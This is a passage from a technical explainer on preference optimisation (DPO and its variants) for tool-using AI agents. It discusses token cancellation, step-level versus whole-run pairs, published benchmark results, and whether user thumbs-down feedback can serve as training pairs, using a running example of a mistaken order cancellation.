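The leftover term doesn't always ruin training. The mDPO method also swaps pictures, but it scored higher than plain DPO in all four of Deng and colleagues' comparisons. It combines the mismatched pairs with ordinary ones and adds an anchor, a term that helps keep the chosen response's probability from falling. When Deng and colleagues removed the anchors from their own method, its score fell by 2.2 points, so the anchor may well explain much of mDPO's advantage.

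### Tokens that both responses have in common

A shared prompt has another consequence, this time inside the responses. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Suppose the two responses are identical until position $m$. Every token before $m$ then follows exactly the same text in both responses and adds the same number to both sums. In the margin, one sum is subtracted from the other, which leaves

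$$\beta \sum_{t \ge m} \log \rho_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \beta \sum_{t \ge m} \log \rho_\theta(y_{l,t})$$

where $\rho_\theta$ of a token is the policy's probability for it, given everything before it, divided by the reference model's.

Many agents write tool calls in JSON, a structured text format, so the calls to `update_address` and `cancel_order` might both begin with `{"name": "`. These opening tokens cancel, and the pair trains the model only from the tool's name onwards. If the agent often gets the opening wrong, the pair doesn't directly correct it, although the opening's probability can still shift because all tokens depend on the same weights. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about models that extract structured records from text, where plain DPO can't directly correct a model's uncertainty about tokens before the first difference.

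If the chosen and rejected responses begin with the same text, moving that text into the prompt would leave the loss unchanged. Step-DPO, a method for mathematical reasoning, uses pairs with the shared text in the prompt. *GAW-PO* (2026) describes Step-DPO as finding the first wrong step in a solution, then contrasting a correct and an incorrect continuation of the correct steps before it.

Identical tokens after the first difference do not cancel. Suppose the agent called `update_address(1182, "41 Elm Street")` and the correction is `update_address(1182, "14 Elm Street")`. "Elm Street" follows 41 in the first call and 14 in the second, so the model computes its probability from different text in each case, and the two probabilities generally differ.

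Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, analyzed one DPO update for two responses that differ in a single token somewhere in the middle. In the chosen response, the update raises the log-probability of the differing token, lowers that of the tokens after it, and leaves that of the tokens before it unchanged. The proof uses a simplified model and assumes that the later tokens are more probable after the chosen token than after the rejected one.

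Their experiment training GPT-2 small, a very small language model, to label the sentiment of tweets fits this result. When the responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response became more probable. When both responses ended in the same extra words, its probability fell, and it fell further with a longer ending.

The tokens that don't cancel are often unimportant. In two datasets of structured records, Fodeh and colleagues found that only about 20% of the tokens in one and 13% in the other encoded the decisions being scored. The rest were mostly brackets, field names and other formatting. Tool calls have a similar structure, so when two long calls differ early, much of the training signal probably comes from formatting too.

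Two common changes to DPO prevent the opening tokens from cancelling. One is to add an SFT term on the chosen response, which covers every token of that response and has no matching term for the rejected response to subtract. Chen and Yuille add such a term to keep the expert's action from losing probability. Fodeh and colleagues apply theirs only to tokens the model is unsure of. When they restricted the term to far fewer tokens, an accuracy score called F1 fell by an average of 18.3 points on one dataset and 4.3 on the other. The term matters there, but the test doesn't separate its effect on opening tokens from its effect on later ones.

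The other change is length normalisation. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens. Suppose the two responses share an opening with a log-probability of −6, and the chosen response has 20 tokens while the rejected one has 10. The opening contributes −0.3 to the chosen side and −0.6 to the rejected side, which adds 0.3 to the margin between them. If the opening's log-probability dropped to −8, it would add 0.4. Training can therefore increase the margin by making the opening less probable whenever the chosen response is longer. The correct `update_address` call is longer than `cancel_order(1182)`, so training on this pair would push the probability of any tool call's opening down slightly.

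According to Yuan and colleagues, Hugging Face's software also averages over tokens when developers select IPO, so the same thing happens there. Chen and Yuille avoid this by scaling the whole difference by one factor, based on the length of the longer action. Common openings then still cancel in the preference term, though not in their SFT term.

### Prompts that look the same

None of the following pairs passes the strict test, but a developer can repair most of them.

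Many system messages include the current time, so replaying a conversation can change the prompt. Suppose the agent cancels the order at 14:02 and a developer replays the conversation at 14:10 to get a better action. The prompts now differ by a token or two. The leftover term is probably tiny, because a few minutes rarely change how good an action is, but the developer can easily remove it by putting the new action under the 14:02 prompt. This fails only if the time matters. If the shop stopped accepting address changes at 14:05, the replayed agent may rightly have told the customer it was too late, which would have been a bad answer at 14:02.

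**The tool list may differ between the two prompts.** For example, the agent may have had no `update_address` tool when it cancelled the order, and the developers added one the next day. Putting the new call under the old prompt would teach the agent to call a tool it doesn't have. The developers can put both actions under the new prompt if `cancel_order` is still on the list and still the wrong choice. Or they can keep the old prompt and use a different chosen action, such as passing the customer to a human colleague. If only a tool's name has changed, the tool list and both calls must use the same name. Chen and Yuille rename tools and change the format of calls during training, but always use one version for the state and both actions of a pair.

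Another customer might ask for an address change in different words and get the right response. Because the two prompts have different tokens even though they mean the same thing, the developer has to move the good action to the first customer's prompt. The action's details usually have to change too. If the second customer's call was `update_address(2207, "3 Oak Lane")`, copying it unchanged would pair a wrong cancellation with a wrong address change. The developer needs to substitute the first customer's order number, 1182, and new address, 14 Elm Street, then check that nothing else in the first conversation makes the call inappropriate.

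Web agents often refer to buttons by number, and reloading a page can change the numbering. "Click 37" may be correct on the new page even though the same button was number 41 on the old one. If the log contains the page as the agent first saw it, the developer can find the button's number there and change the action to match. If the button hadn't loaded yet, the right action may have been to wait. Without a saved copy of the old page, the developer can't reconstruct the prompt, so it is safer to discard the pair. The same applies to agents that work from screenshots, because the image is part of the prompt.

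After the agent cancels the order, the customer writes, "I only wanted to change the address." The agent's next action follows a longer prompt, which includes the `cancel_order` call, its result and the complaint. An apology or a call that restores the order would make no sense before the cancellation. `update_address(1182, "14 Elm Street")` would have been right then because the customer had already given the new address, so it can be the chosen response to the earlier prompt. If the address had first appeared in the complaint, the agent could not have known it, and the better action would have been to ask.

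In longer runs, one different action changes every later state, so the mismatch grows with each step.

### Comparing across prompts on purpose

Good and bad responses to exactly the same prompt can be hard to collect, and some researchers have tried to do without them. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Preference Optimization*, compare every chosen response in a training batch with every rejected one, including those for other prompts. With $M$ chosen and $N$ rejected responses, their loss is

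$$-\frac{1}{MN} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \sigma\Big( \omega_{ij}\, \beta \big[ \log \rho_\theta(y_{w,i}) - \log \rho_\theta(y_{l,j}) \big] \Big)$$

where each ratio uses the response's own prompt. The weight $\omega_{ij}$ depends on how similar the two prompts are. A separate model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the weight shrinks as the distance between the two lists grows. For each chosen response, the weights add up to 1. Pairs of unrelated prompts therefore count for less, but they still affect training.

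The method still leaves out the partition functions. Yin and colleagues argue that similar prompts have roughly equal values of $Z$ and that the lower weights on dissimilar prompts reduce the error for those. They list this assumption as a limitation and suggest that a neural network could estimate $Z$ instead.

The method also assumes that the chosen response to one prompt is better than the rejected response to another, even though nobody compared them. In the toy case, the loss would count B's better action as preferable to A's worse one, although their rewards are equal. The two simplifications are consistent with each other because the labels record which response was good or bad for its own prompt, and implicit rewards are also relative to the prompt. For the best policy in the toy case, all four comparisons between a better and a worse action have the same margin of 2. This may partly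 explain why the method works.

Yin and colleagues tested it on Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 compared the trained models' responses with the chosen responses in the test set.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 72.3% |
| All cross-prompt pairs weighted equally | 68.4% |
| Extra weight on pairs with the same prompt, the rest equal | 69.9% |
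| Weighted by similarity, original pairs split up and shuffled | 75.0% |
| Weighted by similarity, original pairs kept | 78.5% |

Adding comparisons across arbitrary prompts made the model worse than plain DPO, but concentrating on similar prompts made it better. The best result came from keeping the same-prompt pairs in the batch. The reported percentages are all consistent with a test on 256 prompts, which is few enough that gaps of a few points could be chance. When the pairs were split up, the method scored below DPO on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 (61.3% against 63.7%) but above it on the 13-billion-parameter version (70.3% against 63.3%). *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) applies the approach to image generators.

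Pairing agent actions from different prompts because the prompts have similar meanings is risky. Two states can match almost word for word and differ only in whether the order's status is "processing" or "shipped". A similarity model would probably rate them nearly identical, but `update_address` is right in the first and useless in the second. A developer who has a thumbs-down on `cancel_order` and a good action from another conversation would do better to move the good action to the prompt that led to `cancel_order` and check whether it is still right there.

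## An agent's action as the response: single steps and whole runs

A run of ten steps contains ten states, each longer than the one before, and ten actions. A developer building a preference pair from such a run has to decide whether the response is a single action or all ten.

A step-level pair compares two actions in one state, like the pair for the cancelled order. A trajectory-level pair compares two whole runs of the same task, so its prompt is the first state. Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, write the probability of a run $e$ on a task $u$ as

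$$\pi(e \mid u) = \prod_j \pi(a_j \mid u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{j-1})$$

where $a_j$ is the agent's action at step $j$ and $o_j$ is the result that the environment returns. The log-probability of a run is therefore the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions. The agent reads the tool results but doesn't write them, so they don't count towards the sum.

Many agents write a few sentences of reasoning before each tool call. Song and colleagues treat the reasoning and the call as one action, so a preference pair trains both.

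### Ten steps and one mistake

Suppose a customer is moving house and asks the agent to send five orders, 1180 to 1184, to 14 Elm Street. The agent handles one order at a time, calling `get_order` and then `update_address`, so the job takes ten steps. At the sixth step it calls `cancel_order(1182)`. The other nine actions are right, but the run as a whole has failed.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions caused a result. A reviewer who marks the sixth action has already solved it. The developer can then pair the cancellation with the correct `update_address` call, so the loss covers only that decision.

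A trajectory-level pair sets the failed run against a successful one. The DPO gradient has one weight per pair, so training pushes down the log-probabilities of all ten actions in the failed run equally hard. The harm depends on the successful run. If its first five steps are identical, their gradient terms cancel, as they do for any text that both responses share at the start. The terms for the four correct actions after the mistaken order cancellation remain, because those actions follow a different history. After cancelling an order by mistake, the agent should still carry on with the other orders, but training makes those actions less probable. If the successful run began with order 1184 instead, no terms cancel, and training pushes down nine correct actions along with the wrong one.

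Whole-run pairs can still work on average. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, and a run succeeds only if all ten steps are right. About 35% of runs succeed, and a failed run still contains 8.5 correct actions on average. Because correct actions appear in every successful run and in most failed ones, training raises their probability in some places and lowers it in others, and over many pairs these changes largely cancel. Mistakes appear only in failed runs, so training always lowers their probability. But for any given step, only about 15% of pairs contrast a right action with a wrong one, so the agent needs many more whole-run pairs than single-step pairs to learn the same thing.

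Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. Many developers train agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs a task several times and compares each run's reward with the group's average. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) points out that basic GRPO gives every step of a run identical credit. *TAPO* (2026), a paper on search agents, defines "credit misassignment" as giving a useful tool call in a failed run the same negative mark as a useless one. The paper counts a call as useful if the agent still has some chance of success after making it. By this test, `get_order(1180)` was useful and `cancel_order(1182)` was not, assuming that nobody can undo the cancellation. *TACO* (2026) adds the opposite error, in which a run happens to end with the right answer and training therefore reinforces a tool call that contributed nothing.

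### Training on whole runs

Song and colleagues introduced an early example of trajectory-level DPO, exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). They first trained an agent on expert runs with SFT. The agent then attempted each training task once, and the environment scored the attempt. If the score differed from the expert's, the better run became the chosen response and the worse one the rejected response. If the scores were equal, they discarded the pair. After DPO on these pairs, the improved agent could attempt the tasks again and produce new failures to train on.

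They tested the method on three simulated environments. Expert runs averaged 4.9 turns in WebShop (a shopping site), 14.4 in ScienceWorld (school science experiments) and 10.1 in ALFWorld (household tasks). The table gives average rewards out of 100 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. "New" marks tasks that differ from the training tasks.

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new |
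|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on expert runs | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT, with the agent's own successes added | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

The second row is the most informative comparison because that agent, like ETO's, learned from its own exploration, but never from its failures. ETO beat it in every comparison, and by more than 10 points on the new ScienceWorld tasks. PPO's very low scores on ALFWorld are less informative. Song and colleagues attribute them to PPO's instability, especially where the only reward is success or failure, but bad tuning could produce the same scores. The models are also old and small. Still, the results show that an agent can learn from failed runs even when nobody has identified where they went wrong.

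### Does the partition function still cancel?

In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO's derivation fails over many turns. The partition function cancels when both responses follow the same state. In a longer run, they argue, each step has its own partition function $Z(s)$, which depends on the state $s$. Two runs pass through different states once their actions differ, so these terms no longer cancel.

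But the two runs share their first prompt, the task $u$, and Song and colleagues treat each whole run as a single response to it. Their partition function sums over all possible runs of that task, so it depends only on $u$ and cancels as it does in standard DPO.

The two arguments conflict because Shi and colleagues apply the one-turn formula to every step. That formula considers only the reward for the current action, whereas the best policy for a run must also allow for everything that follows. Write $V(s)$ for the value of a state, meaning the reward minus the penalty that the best policy can expect from there to the end of the run. If the same action in the same state always has the same result, the best policy satisfies

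$$r(s_t, a_t) = \beta \log \rho^*(a_t) + V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1})$$

where $\rho^*$ is the best policy's probability for the action divided by the reference model's. When these equations are added up over a run, $V(s_{t+1})$ from one step cancels with the same term from the next. The value after the last step is zero, which leaves

$$\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) = \beta \sum_t \log \rho^*(a_t) + V(s_0)$$

The state-dependent terms cancel within each run, except for $V(s_0)$, which equals $\beta \log Z(u)$ and is the same for both runs because they start from the same prompt. Ordinary DPO on whole runs is therefore sound in a predictable environment.

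In an unpredictable environment, the equation holds only if the average value of the possible next states replaces $V(s_{t+1})$. The terms no longer cancel exactly, and the remainder measures how lucky each run was. For example, two runs might begin with the same six calls, but the order system goes down during the sixth call in one of them. That run scores lower, and training on the pair teaches the agent to avoid whatever it did after the outage, even if it was sensible. A shared first prompt doesn't remove this error. Shi and colleagues' objection therefore holds for agents that work with unreliable websites or unpredictable customers. They concede that no loss can rigorously optimize the goal in such environments and call their own a good approximation.

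RLHF penalizes the policy for choosing differently from the reference model in a given state. Their alternative, DMPO, penalizes it for visiting different combinations of state and action. This makes the partition function the same constant at every step. That constant still appears more times in a long run than in a short one, so DMPO also normalizes for length. The resulting loss resembles ordinary DPO on whole runs but gives earlier actions more weight.

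The published formula for that weight, $(1-\gamma^{T-t})/(1-\gamma^T)$, seems to lack a factor of $\gamma^t$. Here $T$ is the number of steps in the run, $t$ is the step, counted from 0, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. Shi and colleagues say that only the first action counts when γ is 0, but their formula then gives every action a weight of 1. Working through the substitution gives $(\gamma^t - \gamma^T)/(1-\gamma^T)$, which does give weight only to the first action when γ is 0. In the ten-step run with γ at 0.9, the first action would have a weight of 1, the cancellation 0.37 and the last action 0.06. These weights depend only on position, so DMPO would penalize the correct first look-up more than the mistake.

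DMPO did somewhat better than DPO in Shi and colleagues' experiments. When the rejected runs included repeated actions and meaningless text, DMPO scored higher in eight of ten comparisons, often by less than a point. With those runs filtered out, it was about level with ETO on WebShop (70.1 against 69.8) and ahead on familiar ScienceWorld tasks (72.4 against 68.5). The more useful finding is that, with noisy data, DPO's results fell quickly as the rejected runs got longer, while DMPO's held up. A developer who trains on whole runs should probably remove long, repetitive failures first, whichever loss they use.

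### Comparing single steps

Step-level pairs came to agents from mathematics, where Step-DPO (2024) contrasts the first wrong step of a solution with a correct one. The motive, according to *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), is that ordinary DPO performs well on chat but less well on long chains of reasoning. *GPO* (2025) compares ordinary DPO with a version whose pairs share their text up to a critical step. That version did better on all seven reasoning scores, by 1 to 7 points.

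*GPO* also includes a theorem for the case where preferences follow each step's advantage, which is how much the step raises the expected reward compared with the model's usual choice at that point. In that case, step-level DPO has the same best policy as a form of weighted imitation in which a step with advantage $A$ counts $e^{A/\beta}$ times as much as a step with zero advantage. With β at 0.1, a step that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points counts 2.7 times as much. A model can therefore learn about long-term consequences from step-level pairs if the person or program choosing between the actions considers those consequences.

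*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses binary search to find the first error in a run. The method tries several times to finish the task from the middle of the run. If some attempts succeed, the mistake that made the run fail came later, and if none do, it probably came earlier. Three or four such checks are enough for ten steps. The survey also distinguishes labels for whether a step is correct from labels for how much it contributes to the final result. These can differ for an agent. For example, looking up order 1180 twice is a mistake of a sort, but it doesn't harm the customer.

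Another approach estimates each action's value by letting the agent finish the run several times after taking it. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* that these estimates are noisy because developers can practically run only a few attempts per step. Suppose one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 40%. With five attempts for each, the worse action scores higher about 17% of the time, and the two tie another 20%. A dataset built this way would contain many pairs with the chosen and rejected actions swapped.

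The term "step-level" can also mislead, because in Gao and colleagues' version each response contains the next action and the rest of the run. Both responses begin in the same state, so the steps before it no longer affect the loss, but the steps after it are still rewarded or penalized together. In the ten-step example, the four correct actions after the cancellation would still lose probability.

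Reinforcement learning has moved in a similar direction. Ji and colleagues' Tree-GRPO restarts the agent from intermediate states of its own runs, so the runs form a tree. At each branching point, the average reward on one branch can be compared with that on another. They prove that if every continuation from such a point either succeeds or fails, this training and step-level DPO have gradients of the same form:

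$$w \cdot \big( \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{win}} - \nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{loss}} \big)$$

Here $p_{\text{win}}$ and $p_{\text{loss}}$ are the probabilities that the agent will succeed or fail from that point. Only the weight $w$ differs, which is $p_{\text{win}} \times p_{\text{loss}}$ for Tree-GRPO and $\sigma(\beta \log p_{\text{loss}} - \beta \log p_{\text{win}})$ for a simplified version of DPO without the reference model.

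The weights differ most when the agent nearly always fails. If it succeeds 1% of the time, Tree-GRPO's weight is about 0.01, while DPO's is 0.61 with β at 0.1. With reinforcement learning, the agent can't learn much from successes it hardly ever produces, but with DPO it can learn from them if someone else supplies the good action.

Both approaches need two actions from the same state. Tree-GRPO gets them by restarting, which requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. GiGPO, another reinforcement-learning method, uses states that occur more than once across several runs. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GiGPO needs no extra runs but works only to the extent that states repeat. In that paper's method, a judge model selects important states, and the agent runs again from there.

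### Agentic-DPO

Chen and Yuille avoid both restarting and waiting. Their method, Agentic-DPO, starts from a file of expert runs and treats each expert action as the chosen response in its state. The agent in training supplies the rejected one:

1. The agent reads the expert's state and proposes four possible next actions. The software doesn't execute any of them.
2. The program discards proposals that it can't parse and those that match the expert's action, meaning the same tool with the same arguments.
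3. Of the rest, it keeps the one that the agent considers most probable. If none remain, it skips the state for this round.

The rejected action is therefore a mistake the agent is currently likely to make. The procedure repeats for up to five rounds, so the rejected actions continue to reflect the agent's likely mistakes as it changes.

The second step removes only actions identical to the expert's, so an action that is different but just as good can still be labeled as rejected. If the expert looked up order 1180 first and the agent proposed starting with order 1184, the program would record the agent's choice as a mistake. Chen and Yuille call these rejected actions "plausible wrong actions", but the procedure doesn't check that they are wrong.

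Chen and Yuille's length scaling divides beta by the square root of the longer action's token count, so that long messages to customers don't outweigh short tool calls. With their base value of 0.008, the effective beta is 0.0016 for a pair of tool calls with at most 25 tokens and 0.0004 for a pair whose longer action has 400 tokens.

To keep training stable, the recipe also starts with an SFT warm-up on the expert runs and keeps the anchor, an SFT term on the expert's action, in the loss during DPO. Besides the changes of format and tool names, some training examples include an earlier mistake and its correction in the history, so that the agent practises continuing after an error.

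Chen and Yuille removed these parts one at a time with a 2-billion-parameter model on StableToolBench, a test of tool use. The second column of scores is for reworded versions of the same tasks.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy, reworded tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.1 | 52.3 |
| SFT with varied formats and histories | 83.4 | 81.1 |
| Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 85.5 |
| Without the SFT warm-up | 0.0 | 0.0 |
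| Without the SFT anchor | 72.5 | 68.2 |
| Without varied formats and histories | 88.0 | 76.6 |

The preference pairs helped only in combination with continued imitation. Without the warm-up, the agent never produced an action that the software could read, and without the anchor it performed well below the agent trained with SFT on varied data and no preference pairs.

The anchor term is also much stronger than the preference term. In Chen and Yuille's simplified analysis, both push in the same direction at the start of training, but the anchor has a strength of 0.5 and the preference term has a strength of β/2, or 0.004. Some of the gain credited to the pairs may therefore come from further SFT.

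The results most relevant to the running example come from the retail part of τ-bench, where an agent looks up and changes orders while talking to a simulated customer. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs, for three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model. DFT is a variant of SFT that changes how much each token counts and uses no rejected responses.

| Training | 2B | 4B | 9B |
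|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.0 | 20.4 | 21.7 |
| SFT with varied formats and histories | 22.1 | 26.5 | 23.8 |
| DFT | 25.4 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| ETO (whole runs) | 28.5 | 32.6 | 20.9 |
| GRPO | 32.1 | 35.4 | 40.0 |
| Agentic-DPO (single steps) | 35.2 | 38.5 | 41.4 |

With the largest model, Agentic-DPO nearly doubled SFT's score and matched GRPO, since their 1.4-point difference is well within the variation between training runs. But DFT reached 33.0% without any rejected actions, so better imitation alone could account for more than half of Agentic-DPO's improvement over SFT.

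ETO's 20.9% had a standard deviation of 11.8 points, so the three training runs must have ended far apart, which weakens it as evidence against whole-run pairs. With the two smaller models, ETO beat SFT by more than 10 points and came within 7 points of Agentic-DPO. The table supports the view that whole-run training is less reliable, but it doesn't show that such training generally fails.

Agentic-DPO's practical advantage over GRPO is faster training. An Agentic-DPO step took 1.6 times as long as an SFT step, while a GRPO step took 13.6 times as long because the agent had to complete new runs throughout training. Agentic-DPO trained on a quarter of the expert runs also matched SFT trained on all of them with varied formats and histories.

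Its main limitation is that every pair comes from a state the expert reached. An expert doesn't cancel order 1182 by accident, so the data contains no state in which the agent has to explain that cancellation and deal with the result. The inserted mistakes help a little, but they are simple, such as calling the wrong tool and getting an error. Chen and Yuille acknowledge that tasks requiring exploration far beyond the expert's runs may still need reinforcement learning.

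### Preferences that belong to no single step

Some good behaviour consists of several actions that make sense only together. Fetching an apple from a fridge, for example, takes walking there, opening the door and taking the apple. Gao and colleagues use a language model to divide expert runs into such groups of actions. For each group, the agent produces an alternative with the same number of actions from the same starting point. Training combines DPO on whole runs, on continuations from a single step and on these groups, beginning with short groups that are easy to tell apart. Gao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three agent benchmarks. Because both groups in a pair are the same length, these pairs can't teach the agent to do a job in fewer steps.

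Suppose the agent moves all five orders correctly but calls `get_order` again after every update to confirm it worked. Each check is defensible on its own, but together they turn ten calls into fifteen. A reviewer who prefers the shorter run can't point to a wrong action, but a trajectory-level pair can record this preference directly.

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) studied models that can run Python code while solving mathematics problems. They found that the models often ran code for problems they could already solve without it. The researchers trained models on pairs of runs that shared a prompt. The chosen run in each pair reached the right answer with few tool calls, for example none or one, and the rejected run made far more.

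After DPO, the average number of rounds with a tool call fell by 82.8% for ReTool-32B and by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B, while average accuracy rose by 3% and 1%, respectively. But Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 43.3% to 33.3%. This may be chance, since there are only 30 such problems, but it could also be a sign that the model had learned to avoid its tools, which would be expected to reduce accuracy most on harder problems.

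A developer could teach part of this with step-level pairs. In a state where the model already knows the answer, answering would be the chosen response and another tool call the rejected one. But somebody would first have to work out what the model knows at each step, which is much harder than counting the calls in two successful runs.

Whether an agent finishes its task is also a property of the whole run. In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer financial questions with a set of 30 tools per question. They used leading models' runs as the chosen responses and their own SFT model's runs on the same questions as the rejected ones, but only where an automatic evaluation rated the SFT model's run worse.

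| Model and training | Runs without a final answer | Answer quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 10.2% | 2.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT then DPO | 16.3% | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-32B, SFT | 43.9% | 1.93 |
| Qwen3-32B, SFT then DPO | 5.8% | 2.71 |

DPO almost eliminated unfinished runs for the larger model. For the smaller one, unfinished runs became slightly more common, and the average number of tool calls per question rose from 5.8 to 7.0. Cao and colleagues suggest that the smaller model chose its tools less accurately, so it needed more calls and often filled its context window before it could answer. That would also be a credit-assignment problem, because whole-run pairs showed the model that it should gather more evidence but not which of its calls were unnecessary.

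The quality scores need some caution because the researchers used the same evaluation method to select the pairs and to grade the trained models. The share of unfinished runs is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the answer.

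## Whether a thumbs-down is a preference pair

A thumbs-down marks only one response, whether a single action or a whole run. A common claim is that it still amounts to a preference pair. In *Your AI Agent's Mistakes Are a Free Preference Dataset. Stop Deleting Them* (2026), Igor Ganapolsky writes that a thumbs-down on an agent's action is "the action you rejected versus the action you wanted", both for the same task context. Ganapolsky develops ThumbGate, a tool that exports such pairs from coding agents, so the post is not independent evidence for the claim.

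### The claim and its premises

The record in Ganapolsky's post has a field for the action the user wanted, but a thumbs-down click contains no text, so somebody has to fill in that field. This can be hard even when the user writes a correction, as the post's examples show. "No, not that file" doesn't name the right file. A user who tells the agent not to force-push to main (overwrite the history of a project's main branch) may want an ordinary push, a push to another branch or no push at all.

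Ganapolsky also uses the thumbs-down to create a rule that blocks the same tool call next time. A blocking rule needs only the rejected action, so the click and the log are nearly enough to create one. DPO also needs a chosen action to make more probable.

The click provides an unpaired label, which marks a single response as good or bad. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) defines this label as a function that takes a context and a response and returns 1 for positive feedback or 0 for negative. Products mostly collect this kind of feedback. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang et al., 2026) notes that users rarely want to compare several responses, but they produce likes and clicks in ordinary use. With an unpaired label, the program has an implicit reward for only one response, so it can't compute the DPO margin or the loss.

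A thumbs-down is a preference pair only if all of the following are true:

1. The click refers to one identifiable action.
2. It judges how well that action served the task.
3. A better action was available in the same state.
4. Somebody has written down that better action in a form the model could have produced.
5. The reviewer judged both actions on what the agent knew at the time.

The original cancelled order meets every condition except one: nobody wrote down the correct action. The reviewer marked the `cancel_order` call itself, because it was the wrong action. The order hadn't shipped, `update_address` was on the tool list, and the customer had already given the new address. Anyone who reads the log can write the missing call in a few seconds, so the claim looks almost right in this case, but small changes to the story break the other conditions too.

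### Variants of the cancelled order

A reviewer can press thumbs-down on a response that came after the actual mistake. Suppose the agent misreads the order number and looks up 1128, another order by the same customer. It changes the address on that order and accurately reports the change. The reviewer presses thumbs-down under the report because that is where the button is. If the developer uses the report as the rejected response, training makes an honest report less probable and doesn't directly correct the look-up. The developer could still make a useful pair by choosing a report that points out the wrong number, but that pair would teach the agent to recover from the mistake rather than avoid it.

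With real agents, one user reaction usually covers many actions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) describes almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The sessions contain about 229,000 user messages and 2 million tool calls, or nearly nine calls per message. Users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in 45.7% of turns, and many of these reactions must each apply to many calls.

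A complaint may also be about an earlier agent turn. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users of coding agents from recorded sessions, instructs its judge to count negative reactions to either the agent's last turn or an earlier one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) assumes that feedback in chatbot logs is about the latest response and lists this assumption as a limitation.

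A thumbs-down doesn't show whether a better action was available. The agent looks up order 1182, finds that it has already shipped, and tells the customer it is too late to change the address. The customer presses thumbs-down. If the shop can't redirect parcels, the explanation may have been the best available action, and the chosen response would have to be something worse, such as a false promise. If a human colleague could have called the delivery company, a better action existed.

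**The two actions were equally good.** A customer with five orders wants all of them sent to Elm Street. The agent starts with order 1180, and a reviewer who would have started with 1184 presses thumbs-down. If the developer uses the reviewer's choice as the chosen response, DPO trains the model on a personal habit in the same way it would train on the correction of a wrong cancellation.

Stray thumbs-down clicks would not cancel out over many reviews, because reviewers can only rate actions the agent took. If the agent starts with 1180 in nine runs out of ten, about nine out of ten stray clicks will land on that choice. Training would then push the agent away from its usual order of work for no reason.

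Pan and colleagues illustrate clear and unclear cases with two examples. In the first, a user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM and one of two responses changes the time to 2 PM, so annotators are likely to agree. In the second, one response offers practical help and the other sympathy, and both are reasonable, so the labels will vary. The wrong cancellation is like the rescheduling error, which suggests that clicks on an agent's outright mistakes may be more reliable than clicks on conversation. However, Pan and colleagues don't measure the disagreement in either example.

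**The harm showed only later.** The agent changes the address to 14 Elm Street, as the customer asked. A week later the parcel comes back, because the customer lives at number 41 and mistyped it. A reviewer who knows about the return might give the `update_address` call a thumbs-down. But DPO trains on the state before the call, which contained no sign of the error. The model can't learn from this pair to recognise a mistyped number. It can only learn to change addresses less readily, or to ask for confirmation if that is the chosen response. Asking might be a good policy if many parcels came back, but a single return is weak evidence for it.

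Requests that arrive late cause the same problem much more often. *SWE-WhatIf* tells its judge not to count a message as pushback if it only adds information the agent could not have had. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should be vegan. They had a model check complaints from real conversations, and it judged that only 47.9% would apply to everyone who asked the same question. A human annotator agreed with 86.1% of the 165 verdicts they reviewed, so the figure is approximate, but it suggests that about half of such complaints express personal wishes.

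A thumbs-down without a comment doesn't specify the better action. A written complaint may partly specify it. For example, "I only wanted to change the address" indicates the right tool, but somebody still has to turn it into `update_address(1182, "14 Elm Street")`.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much the missing details matter. They took a strong model's answers to difficult questions, mainly about software, mathematics and logic, and had another model insert one error in each. In one example, a command that should delete only inactive accounts is missing its condition, so it deletes every account. Two models then tried to repair the answers, with different amounts of feedback. The table shows the percentage of errors they fixed.

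| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What the problem is | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

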